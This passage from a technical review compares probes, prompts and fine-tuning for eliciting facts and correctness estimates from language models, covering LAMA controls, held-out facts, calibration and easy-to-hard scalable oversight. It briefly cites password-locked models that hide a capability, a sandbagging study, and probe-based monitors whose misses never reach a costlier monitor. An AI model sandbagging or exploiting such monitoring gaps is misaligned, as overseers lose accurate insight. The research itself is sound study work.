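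Random labels test whether a probe's high score reflects only its capacity to memorise. They work for parts of speech because the same words recur in training and testing, but they don't help much with held-out facts. If we assign birthplaces at random, no method can use Dante's to predict John Donne's, so every method would score at chance however much it had learned from patterns in the real data.

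Researchers have criticised the random-label control even in probing, the field it comes from. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible method for the random task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the task quite unlike language. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so the score depends on the model as well as the probe. Random labels remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes.

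### Starting from random weights

Zhong and colleagues used a control that suits facts better. They replaced BERT's weights with random ones and ran each method again. The random model contains no facts, so anything it gets right must come from the training data.

After fine-tuning, BERT-base with random weights got 19.8% of the test facts right. It got 19.9% with prompt vectors trained by OptiPrompt, the paper's own method, which closely resembles P-tuning. With BERT's pretrained weights, fine-tuning scored 51.9% and OptiPrompt 50.8%, compared with 30.6% for hand-written prompts.

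Fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million of BERT's weights, while OptiPrompt trains only a few thousand numbers per relation. Yet the two methods learned the same amount from the training data alone. For BERT, then, there is no more reason to think that fine-tuning teaches facts than that tuned prompts do. There is somewhat more reason to think so for other models. On ALBERT, another Google model, fine-tuning beat OptiPrompt by 8.2 points with pretrained weights and by 4.2 points with random ones, so about half of its lead could come from learning more patterns in the training data.

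A low score on the random model doesn't fully rule out that a method learns answers from its training data, because random networks are hard to train. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random BERT, but it found prompts that made the pretrained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six of the relations.

Zhong and colleagues therefore also sorted the facts into "easy" and "hard". They called a fact easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training data alone: the name-based classifier, a version of BERT fine-tuned from random weights, or a version fine-tuned after only its word vectors were randomised. About 31% of the facts in LAMA are easy.

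| % correct, BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt improved on the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of the "additional knowledge" it found in BERT may have come from AutoPrompt's training data. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is better evidence of recall. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may still follow patterns that their classifiers missed.

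Fichtel and colleagues didn't split their fine-tuned BERT's scores into easy and hard facts, but it scored about 48% overall. By a rough calculation, a model that got every easy fact right and recalled only 24.3% of the hard ones would score about the same. Their headline result is therefore compatible with fine-tuning having brought out no additional facts, though OptiPrompt's results make that unlikely.

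Probes also learn from labels, so a fair comparison requires running every trained method on both the real model and a copy with random weights, and reporting both scores.

### Training on some facts and testing others

The most direct test of recall is to train a model on some facts and then ask it about others that don't depend on them. The training can teach the model the format and the kind of answer to give, but not the answers to the second set of questions. If the score on the untrained facts rises, the original model must have contained them.

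Fichtel and colleagues ran an approximate version of this test. They left out one relation at a time, fine-tuned BERT on the other 40 and tested it on the missing one. The first three columns below are their results, and the last is from Zhong and colleagues.

| % correct, BERT-base | Hand-written prompt, no training | Fine-tuned on all relations | Fine-tuned without this relation | Random weights, fine-tuned |
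|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 72.3 |
| Music genre | 0.8 | 64.3 | 7.6 | 55.4 |
| Citizenship | 0.0 | 47.4 | 0.4 | 10.1 |
| Subclass of | 30.7 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 16.0 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Capital of | 73.8 | 51.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 41 | 31.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 21.0 |

On average, fine-tuning BERT on other relations didn't help. It scored 30.5% on the relation left out, compared with 31.1% without fine-tuning. Nearly all of the 17-point gain depended on seeing other examples of the same relation.

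The gain was uneven across the individual rows. Most of the improvement on continents and music genres could come from learning the most common answer, since a model with random weights does nearly as well. Fine-tuning made BERT worse on birthplaces and capitals, where a model can't do well just by giving the most common answer.

For citizenship, by contrast, the training data can't easily explain the score of 47.4%, because the random model gets only 10.1%. The original 0.0% comes from the ungrammatical prompt "X is ___ citizen". A paraphrased prompt gets 41.5% from BERT with no change to its weights. Most of the gain is therefore probably recall, helped in some cases by guessing a person's country from their name. The test with the relation left out missed this recall completely because the original prompt still didn't indicate to BERT what kind of answer was needed.

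The test can also miss knowledge when a prompt is ambiguous, as in the continent row. LAMA uses the same sentence, "X is located in ___", for continents and countries. A model trained on countries but not continents will tend to answer with a country, which probably explains the fall to 3.6%. So a failure on untrained facts is weak evidence that the model doesn't know them.

A rise is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive when the relations resemble each other. "Subclass of" rose from 30.7% to 48.2% without training on that relation. Many of its answers are the last word of the subject, as in "edible mushroom is a subclass of mushroom". BERT could have learned to copy from the subject by training on relations such as "named after", where the answer is also often part of the subject's name.

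### A test with 800 medical terms

Arbitrary code numbers are much closer to independent facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms in which each term has an identifier. Knowing that the identifier for ataxia is HP:0001251, for example, doesn't help anyone work out the identifier for another symptom.

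Researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, on 800 pairs of terms and identifiers, each phrased in five ways. Before training, the model got 22 of the 800 right (2.8%). After 20 passes through the data, it had acquired 71.9%, counting a pair as acquired once the model first got it right.

The model was tested on the same pairs it was trained on, so it could have reached 71.9% by memorising them, and the large rise in its score is not by itself evidence of elicitation. In a second experiment, the researchers took 800 pairs from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, trained the model on 400 and tested it on the other 400. The model already knew 21 of the withheld pairs. Of the remaining 379, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point during training.

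The 71.9% and the 5.8% come from different catalogues, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of memorisation. A stricter comparison would use trained and withheld pairs from the same catalogue. But the gap is so large that most of the 71.9% was almost certainly learned during fine-tuning.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also looked for facts that the model could sometimes recall before training. They sampled 50 answers for each term and called a pair latent if at least one was right. Latent symptom pairs took 2.9 passes to learn on average, while the others took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent pairs and 69.7% of the others. These percentages imply that only about 8% of the pairs were latent, so the great majority of the gain came from pairs for which none of the 50 answers had been right.

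(Fifty samples can miss weak knowledge. If the model gives the right identifier 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 answers will be right.)

Latent knowledge mattered even more for the withheld gene pairs. Only about 40 were latent, and the 22 successes were concentrated among these. The other 338 or so hardly improved. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out facts it doesn't teach, but it did so for very few of the withheld pairs.

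Fine-tuning also made the model lose facts. Of the 43 gene pairs it knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. It was much less likely to lose pairs in the training set than withheld ones. The net gain on the withheld pairs was therefore smaller than 22 and may have been close to zero. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* also found that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced factual recall. A fine-tuned model's score can therefore understate or overstate what the original model knew.

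### How little training is enough?

If a model already knows something, a small amount of training should bring it out. Fichtel and colleagues tested this for BERT by varying the number of training facts per relation. One fact made no difference, and ten lowered BERT's score from 31.1% to about 24%. Thirty improved it, 50 gave about 44%, and the full set of up to 1,000 added only another four points. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that such a small amount of data mostly adapts knowledge BERT already has.

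The wording of the prompt also hardly mattered after training. BERT had scored 6.4% on bare prompts such as "Albert Einstein place of birth ___" before training, but afterwards it scored as well on them as on full sentences. This supports their interpretation, since part of what BERT learned was how to read the question.

But 50 examples are also enough for a model to learn that most of the places in the continent questions are in Antarctica. Quick improvement is evidence of recall only if the model can't use patterns in the training examples to guess the test answers. Greenblatt's password-locked models avoid this problem because the researchers knew the models already had the capability before a few demonstrations restored it.

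The medical study measured this more recently, on facts with no such shortcuts. When at least a tenth of the model's sampled answers were right before training, it learned the pair in one pass on average, or five examples. Weaker latent pairs took 3.4 passes. The training examples contained the answers, but the speed of learning still separates facts the model could already sometimes produce from facts that were new to it. A researcher could plot the same learning curve for any fine-tuned baseline to see whether the gain comes in the first pass or builds up slowly.

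Current models should encode many facts that fine-tuning could help them recall. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning involves no training, so it can't have taught the models these facts, although they may sometimes have inferred an answer from other facts. The study didn't include fine-tuning, but its facts would make a better test than LAMA. One could fine-tune an open model such as Gemma 3 on half of the facts that it encodes but can't recall directly, then test it on the other half. Facts that the model doesn't encode would serve as the control.

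### What the original model has to contain

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested what the original model contributes by combining random labels with held-out subjects. They started from a relation the model had seen in pre-training, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on statements such as "the emblem of Italy shows the crab", set in a fictional novel, without mentioning continents, and then asked about places that weren't in the training set. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

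The model can't have learned that Munich goes with crabs from pre-training, or from the training examples alone. To answer correctly, it has to group Munich with Paris using something it already had. Mehri and Schütze also averaged accuracy over the possible answers, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common one, which removes LAMA's Antarctica problem. Names may still contain clues in some relations. For instance, a model could group all Chevrolets together without any information about who makes them.

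The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on new subjects varied by relation. The best predictor of that accuracy was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the two accuracies had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92.

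The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. The probe's accuracy still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for four other explanations at once (recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pre-training text).

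The fine-tuned models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a model gives Munich the label for Asia, we can check whether the probe also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The probe's top three answers included 21.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers between subjects. For the original model's own top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

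These results are correlations, and they concern building new facts on old ones rather than eliciting an answer that the model fails to give. But they suggest that probes and fine-tuning use much the same information in the original model. Fine-tuning is likely to do well where a linear probe does, so a successful probe makes it more important to run the fine-tuning baseline. The results are another reason to interpret a failure on held-out facts cautiously, because a model may be able to state a fact that fine-tuning can't build on.

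## Predicting whether a model's answer is correct

Researchers can also use prompts, probes and fine-tuning to estimate the probability that a model's answer is right. The labels then record whether each of the model's answers was right, and the method learns from them to estimate this probability for new answers. If a model answers that Sting is a police officer, the estimate should be low. Such estimates help users decide which answers to check.

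### Three ways to use the same graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared probing with fine-tuning on six open models. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all came out in 2023. The models answered questions from 16 public datasets, including BoolQ and SciQ. The researchers graded the answers and used about 20,000 of them to train three versions of a correctness predictor:

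- *Probe*: a small neural network reads the last-layer activations for the question and proposed answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is right.
- *LoRA*: the same kind of network sits on top, but training also adds rank-8 LoRA matrices to the language model, so its activations can change.
- *LoRA + Prompt*: the prompt asks whether the proposed answer is correct and offers two options, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. LoRA training teaches the model to choose the right one, without a separate network.

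The comparison is matched, so comparing Probe with LoRA shows the effect of letting the activations change, and comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt shows the effect of asking the model in words whether its answer is correct.

Training a model to grade answers can also shift its other predictions. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues penalised the tuned model for moving away from the original. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ is the tuned model's, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

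$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$ is the average of $\log(p/m)$ over tokens drawn from $p$. The penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly. It applies only to the tokens of the answer.

The penalty had a large effect on expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

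$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 90 right, then gives another 100 with 70% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 20 points, which average to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10%.

Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. Without the penalty, the tuned models separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well, but their confidence was poorly calibrated. A researcher who left out the penalty might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning is a poor way to get calibrated estimates.

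### Why the probe did well on only one kind of question

The test was MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Kapoor and colleagues used the usual multiple-choice version and an open-ended one, in which the model wrote its own answer without seeing the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, the accuracy calculated from its grades differed from the accuracy calculated from human grades by 8.7 points on average.

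In Kapoor and colleagues' charts of MMLU scores, the frozen probe was enough to beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required both LoRA and a prompt asking whether the answer was correct.

The untrained methods had different weaknesses. Asking models for their confidence as a percentage ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the weaker trained versions did, but the percentages were poorly calibrated. Sampling ten answers and checking how many agreed gave good calibration but a poor ranking. Using stronger models helped little. On open-ended questions, the best model with an untrained method had an AUROC far below that of a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest fine-tuned model.

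The probe's uneven results probably reflect what the last layer contains. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is a single letter, so the activations that produce it also determine how probable it is relative to the other letters. Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen letter was already a good guide to correctness, and a better one in stronger models, so these activations contain information that a probe can use.

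An open-ended answer can take many forms. A model that is sure of a diagnosis may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so a low probability for either phrase doesn't mean that it is unsure. Accordingly, the length-adjusted probability of the answer generally didn't predict whether it was right. Once the model has written the answer, the last layer mainly has to predict the next token, which rarely depends on whether the answer was correct. LoRA can change the earlier layers so that they compute this, and the question in words tells the model what to compute. (The experiment shows that the frozen last layer wasn't enough, but it doesn't test this explanation.)

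A better probe might have narrowed the gap. Kapoor and colleagues probed only the last layer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tried every layer and kept the best. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* found that middle layers can give better estimates of a material's bandgap, an electronic property, than the model's text output, though the advantage was smaller for another property. The open-ended result therefore shows only that fine-tuning beats a last-layer probe, which may be a weak baseline.

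An earlier and smaller study gives exact figures for multiple-choice questions. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration-Tuning*, tested several ways of getting a confidence score from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 7B:

| Source of the confidence score | ECE on multiple-choice MMLU |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 22.7% |
| Same, rescaled using other datasets | 31.0% |
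| Same, rescaled using MMLU's training questions | 12.5% |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 20.3% |
| Asking whether the answer is right, before fine-tuning on graded answers | 15.3% |
| Asking whether the answer is right, after fine-tuning on graded answers | 12.1% |

In this study, the probe did worse than simply asking the model, which conflicts with the later study's result. The later study used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, tested six models instead of one, and rescaled the confidence scores before comparing them. Any of these changes could explain the conflict. Fine-tuning did better than the probe in both studies.

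The third row of the table shows a strong simple baseline, rescaling, which divides the model's scores by one fitted constant (the temperature) before the softmax. Rescaling reduced the ECE to 12.5% when the temperature was fitted on labels from MMLU itself, but made the ECE worse when it was fitted on labels from other datasets. Fine-tuning reached 12.1% using labels from other datasets, so its main advantage here was that the training carried over to new questions.

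The ECE alone isn't enough to judge these methods, since always giving 49.3% confidence, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on MMLU, would achieve a perfect ECE of zero. The accuracy of the yes/no judgements is more informative. It was 53.0% before fine-tuning, barely better than the 50.7% from always answering "no", and rose to 64.0% afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that in some subjects the ECE improved mainly because the tuned model gave more cautious probabilities.

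### How many labels it takes, and how far the training carries over

Kapoor and colleagues tried fine-tuning on as few as 200 graded answers. About 1,000 were enough for fine-tuning to beat the untrained methods on open-ended MMLU, and they were almost as useful as 20,000. Extra examples kept helping, but by less after about 5,000.

The tuned models also estimated their reliability about as well in social science as in other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers transferred poorly to open-ended ones. LoRA + Prompt, also trained only on multiple-choice answers, did better on open-ended answers than even a probe trained on them.

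Programming was a harder test, because the training data included none. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy LeetCode problems, and the researchers compared LoRA + Prompt with an untrained true/false question:

| Model | Solutions correct | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, untrained | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 70.2% | 21.4% |
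| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Fine-tuning improved the ranking for all three models but made calibration slightly worse for two. LLaMA-2's 46.4% suggests that, on average, it gave its solutions about a 50% chance of being right, though only two were. Its AUROC of 0.800 is also very uncertain because it depends on those two correct solutions.

These models are old, and the benefit may be smaller with newer ones. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, an informal post on a forum run by Nous Research, describes a preliminary attempt to use the method on phi-4, a later Microsoft model, with about 20,000 examples. The results were "not substantially better than baselines". This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison before assuming that fine-tuning still has as large an advantage.

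### Knowledge of itself or knowledge of the subject

A model trained in this way may have learned to report knowledge about itself. Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022 that models are best at judging their own answers. If self-knowledge explained the results, LLaMA-2 should be better than other models at predicting LLaMA-2's mistakes.

In one pairing that Kapoor and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct. Mistral has no access to LLaMA-2's activations, so it must have used the question and the answer. It may have more knowledge of the subjects. If so, fine-tuning still elicits knowledge, but about chemistry or history rather than about the model itself.

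The result weakens the case for self-knowledge without ruling it out, because Mistral's greater ability could outweigh an advantage LLaMA-2 has on its own answers. Suppose a model's score depends on how good it is at judging answers, how easy the answers are to judge, and a bonus $s$ when the answers are its own. If these three effects simply add up, and $S_{ML}$ is Mistral's score on LLaMA-2's answers, then

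$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{MM} + S_{LL}) - (S_{ML} + S_{LM})\big]$$

In a made-up example, Mistral has an AUROC of 0.80 on its own answers and 0.76 on LLaMA-2's, while LLaMA-2 has 0.72 on its own and 0.70 on Mistral's. Mistral predicts the correctness of LLaMA-2's answers better than LLaMA-2 does, but $s$ is still 0.03. To show self-knowledge, researchers would have to report all four scores and find a clearly positive $s$.

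In a control more damaging to the probe, Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that separate models produce to summarise a text. The classifiers did about as well as the probe on open-ended questions without using the activations of the model that wrote the answers. The probe's score is therefore not evidence that it read an internal signal of correctness.

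These classifiers probably learn, in part, which topics are hard. To test this, the researchers replaced the models' answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original correct/incorrect labels. A model trained on this data could learn which questions LLaMA-2 or Mistral tends to get wrong, but not how to check an answer. It did about as well as the probe, and much worse than a model fine-tuned on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions could therefore explain the probe's performance, but normal fine-tuning also taught the models to judge the answers.

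### Claims that models know more than they output

A stronger claim is that a model's activations hold correct answers that it fails to give. Gekhman and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Orgad and colleagues with hinting at this, and with evidence that classifiers trained on hidden states can improve performance. They say that nobody had clearly defined hidden knowledge or the conditions for demonstrating it, which they then set out to do. A model has hidden knowledge, in their definition, if some method that reads its internal computations ranks answers better than every method that uses only its output probabilities:

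$$K(\text{internal}) > \max_{S\,\in\,\text{external}} K(S) + \Delta$$

$K$ is the average per-question AUROC, and $\Delta$ is a margin for statistical significance.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each model produced 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another language model judged which were right. In each model, the linear probe ranked answers better than all three output scores did. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

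For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, so the researchers added the correct one by hand. The probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one in about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. If a question had 20 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first about one time in 21.

This design avoids two of the problems above. The probe can't raise $K$ by recognising hard topics, and poor calibration can't explain the gap because $K$ depends only on how the answers rank.

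However, the design doesn't include a fine-tuned baseline, as only the probe learned from labels. Kapoor's LoRA + Prompt is essentially a fine-tuned version of one of the three output scores, the probability of "True", and it needed only about 1,000 graded answers. Both studies used an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, so this baseline would be easy to add.

Without that baseline, the result supports only the claim that a linear probe trained with labels can extract information about correctness that three standard scores from the unmodified model don't capture. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study could test only three, so the probe's advantage over the best possible score may be smaller than 40%. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings with the same labels would also show how much of the probe's advantage depends on the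 model's activations.

If a fine-tuned Mistral performed as well as the probe, a little training would have been enough to elicit the information. If the probe still did clearly better, the case for deeply hidden knowledge would be much stronger than it is now. The best test would use the 9% of questions whose answers the model never gave. A researcher could fine-tune the model on other questions and see whether it started to give those answers.

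In *LUMOS*, a newer study with the same omission, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they could check which facts had appeared in training. They report that, for entities that appeared only once, the models' activations separated answers with a score of 84%, while the models expressed the facts only 54% of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models.

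They also asked the models to check their own multiple-choice answers. On academic questions whose facts had appeared in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's self-check was right 28.0% of the time, while the linear probe scored 80.2%. The model had answered 75.5% of these questions correctly, so a self-check that always replied "incorrect" would have been right 24.5% of the time. On the questions from web pages, the self-check was right 34.3% of the time, and always replying "incorrect" would have scored 29.9%. The self-check therefore seems to have returned "incorrect" almost regardless of the answer, much as the small Qwen3 model judged every conclusion valid. A fitted threshold should be the first thing to try before attributing the gap between the self-check and the probe to hidden knowledge.

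In the 32-billion-parameter model, the self-check rose to 83.8% on the academic questions and the linear probe scored 71.3%. Always replying "correct" would have scored 83.0%, so the reversal doesn't show that the larger model could judge its own answers. For both models, the self-check's score depends mostly on which reply the model defaults to.

On questions about events after the models' release, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model's linear probe fell to about 51%. This suggests that the probe relies partly on what the model learned in training. But Ye and colleagues kept only the recent questions that all three OLMo 2 models consistently got wrong in open-ended form, so these questions were also unusually hard.

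### What the methods cost

Even when probes are less accurate than fine-tuning, they have the advantage of needing very little compute. The model runs once on each training example to produce its activations. For 20,000 examples and a model with 4,096 activations per token, one layer's last-token activations take up about 160 megabytes, and fitting a small classifier to them is quick. Fine-tuning runs the whole model forwards and backwards for every update. Kapoor and colleagues made 10,000 updates with 32 examples each, or about 16 passes through 20,000 examples. Each run took one to three GPU days on four 48-gigabyte cards.

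Storage and compute requirements also differ. The estimates below are for LLaMA-2 7B, assuming that LoRA adapts two square matrices in each of the model's 32 layers at rank 8, and that the original model generates the answers.

| | Linear probe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored for each task | 4,097 | 4.2 million | 6.7 billion |
| Size at 16-bit precision | 8 kilobytes | 8 megabytes | 13 gigabytes |
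| Extra work per answer | A few thousand multiplications | A second run of the model | A second run of a separate model |

Letting the tuned model write the answers too would avoid the second run, but when Kapoor and colleagues tried this in *Calibration-Tuning*, accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and the ECE rose from 12.1% to 13.6%. With LoRA, keeping both the original and tuned models takes fairly little extra memory because they share the original weights.

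In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the methods' accuracy and compute on a different task, spotting conversations that might lead to significant harm. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on real-world data unlike the training set. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, with about a millionth of the computation.

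A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while a linear probe takes about two per activation. For a monitor with 8 billion parameters and a probe that reads 4,096 activations, the ratio is about 2 million to one. The probe adds so little compute because it reuses activations from a model that is already running. If it needed a separate model to produce them, nearly all of this advantage would disappear.

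The probes' good results here are compatible with Kapoor's open-ended results. The text of a conversation often shows whether it is high-stakes, so a model is likely to represent this anyway, whereas checking an answer takes knowledge of the subject. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending the conversations it flags to a more expensive monitor. If the probe flagged 2% of conversations, running the monitor would cost 98% less than running it on all of them, but harmful conversations that the probe missed would never reach the monitor.

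## Training on easy or unreliable labels

The comparisons so far used labels that were mostly right, because researchers already had the correct answers to questions about record labels or chemistry. But elicitation would be most useful on questions that people can't answer or check reliably, where good labels are scarce. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that even people who have PhDs, or are studying for one, can get up to 40% of some physics problems wrong. Researchers call the problem of training models on tasks that people struggle to judge *scalable oversight*.

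People can still label easier questions correctly, or label the hard questions with some mistakes. Researchers simulate both situations using questions whose answers they know, so they can check how well each method did.

Fine-tuning's earlier advantage may not hold when the training labels are easy or unreliable. Fine-tuning can adjust more weights than a probe, which may have only a few thousand, so it can learn more from the labels but also pick up more of their faults.

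### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase and colleagues trained Llama-2-70b on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, using few-shot prompts, linear probes and QLoRA. They measured the result with the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot score, "Easy" is the score after training on easy questions, and "Hard" is the score after training on the same number of hard ones. In an example from a talk by Hase and colleagues, the three scores are 83.1%, 89.7% and 89.9%. The SGR is therefore (89.7 − 83.1) / (89.9 − 83.1) = 6.6 / 6.8, or 97%, which means that training on easy questions gave almost as much improvement as training on hard ones.

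The study used four public datasets. ARC contains science questions from US schools, and the MMLU questions cover maths, computer science and natural science. StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8k has maths word problems. The table gives the SGR for few-shot prompts, with 95% margins of error.

| Dataset | Easy questions | Hard questions | SGR on hard questions |
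|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues report an SGR of 70% to 100% across these results and two other ways of dividing up ARC. The estimate is precise only for ARC. On StrategyQA, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so easy examples could have been useless or better than hard ones. The p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes the results as statistically significant. The intervals are wide partly because there are few hard questions (333 for GSM8k) and partly because the SGR divides by a gap that may be only a few points. When the test set includes questions of every difficulty, the estimates rise to between 87% and 100%,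 and all are significant.

A model can also have a high SGR and still do poorly. With few-shot prompting, accuracy on the hard GSM8k problems was only 24–28%, whatever the difficulty of the examples in the prompt.

### Which method did best

The SGR divides a method's gain from training on easy questions by the same method's gain from training on hard ones, so it can't show which method is best. Suppose a zero-shot query scores 50% on hard questions. One method reaches 52% after training on either easy or hard questions, for an SGR of 100%. Another reaches 58% with easy questions and 60% with hard ones, for an SGR of 80%. The second method is the better choice for someone who has only easy labels.

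Hase and colleagues also report accuracy for each method after training on randomly chosen questions and testing on questions of every difficulty:

| Llama-2-70b, % correct | Zero-shot query | Few-shot prompt (8 or 10 labels) | Linear probe (160 labels) | QLoRA (160 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 48.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| StrategyQA, direct answer | 62.4 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
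| StrategyQA, reasoning first | – | 72.9 | – | 75.1 |
| GSM8k, reasoning first | 4.8 | 56.2 | – | 52.6 |

Few-shot prompts did best on ARC, MMLU and GSM8k, even though they used at most a sixteenth as many labels as the trained methods. The probe and QLoRA used the same number of labels, and neither clearly did better. Their scores are within 0.3 points of each other on ARC and MMLU, and the probe's 2.4-point lead on StrategyQA is within a rough margin of error of 2.7 points.

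These scores don't establish how the methods rank on hard questions alone. College questions make up about a third of the MMLU set. If the probe matched the few-shot prompt on those, the prompt would have to lead by nearly 6 points on the high-school questions to be 3.8 points ahead overall. That is possible, but a lead on both kinds of question is more likely. Hase and colleagues name few-shot prompting and QLoRA as the two most effective methods when they compare SGR across methods.

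QLoRA is probably on that list largely because of written reasoning. When Llama-2-70b wrote out its reasoning on StrategyQA before answering, QLoRA's score rose by 8.7 points and the few-shot prompt's by only 2.8. The probe can't benefit from written reasoning because its input is only the question and a candidate answer. This is an advantage of fine-tuning over that kind of probe, but the comparison isn't quite matched. The training examples for reasoning included explanations written by people, which contain much more information than a "yes" or "no".

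The QLoRA baseline may also have been weak. It made only about 12 weight updates, and Hase and colleagues had chosen its settings using a smaller Llama model on ARC. A prompt with ten examples got more correct answers from the same model, so QLoRA hadn't brought out everything the model could do. Kapoor and colleagues needed about 1,000 graded answers before fine-tuning beat untrained methods on open-ended questions, which suggests that 160 may be too few.

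### What the easy examples contribute

Like the tests on held-out facts, easy-to-hard training helps to distinguish what a model already knew from what fine-tuning taught it. Labels for third-grade science questions can't contain the answers to college physics questions, so any improvement in a model's physics score must come mostly from what it already knew. Hase and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest that the easy examples may encourage the model to answer using a general internal representation of truth that works at any level of difficulty.

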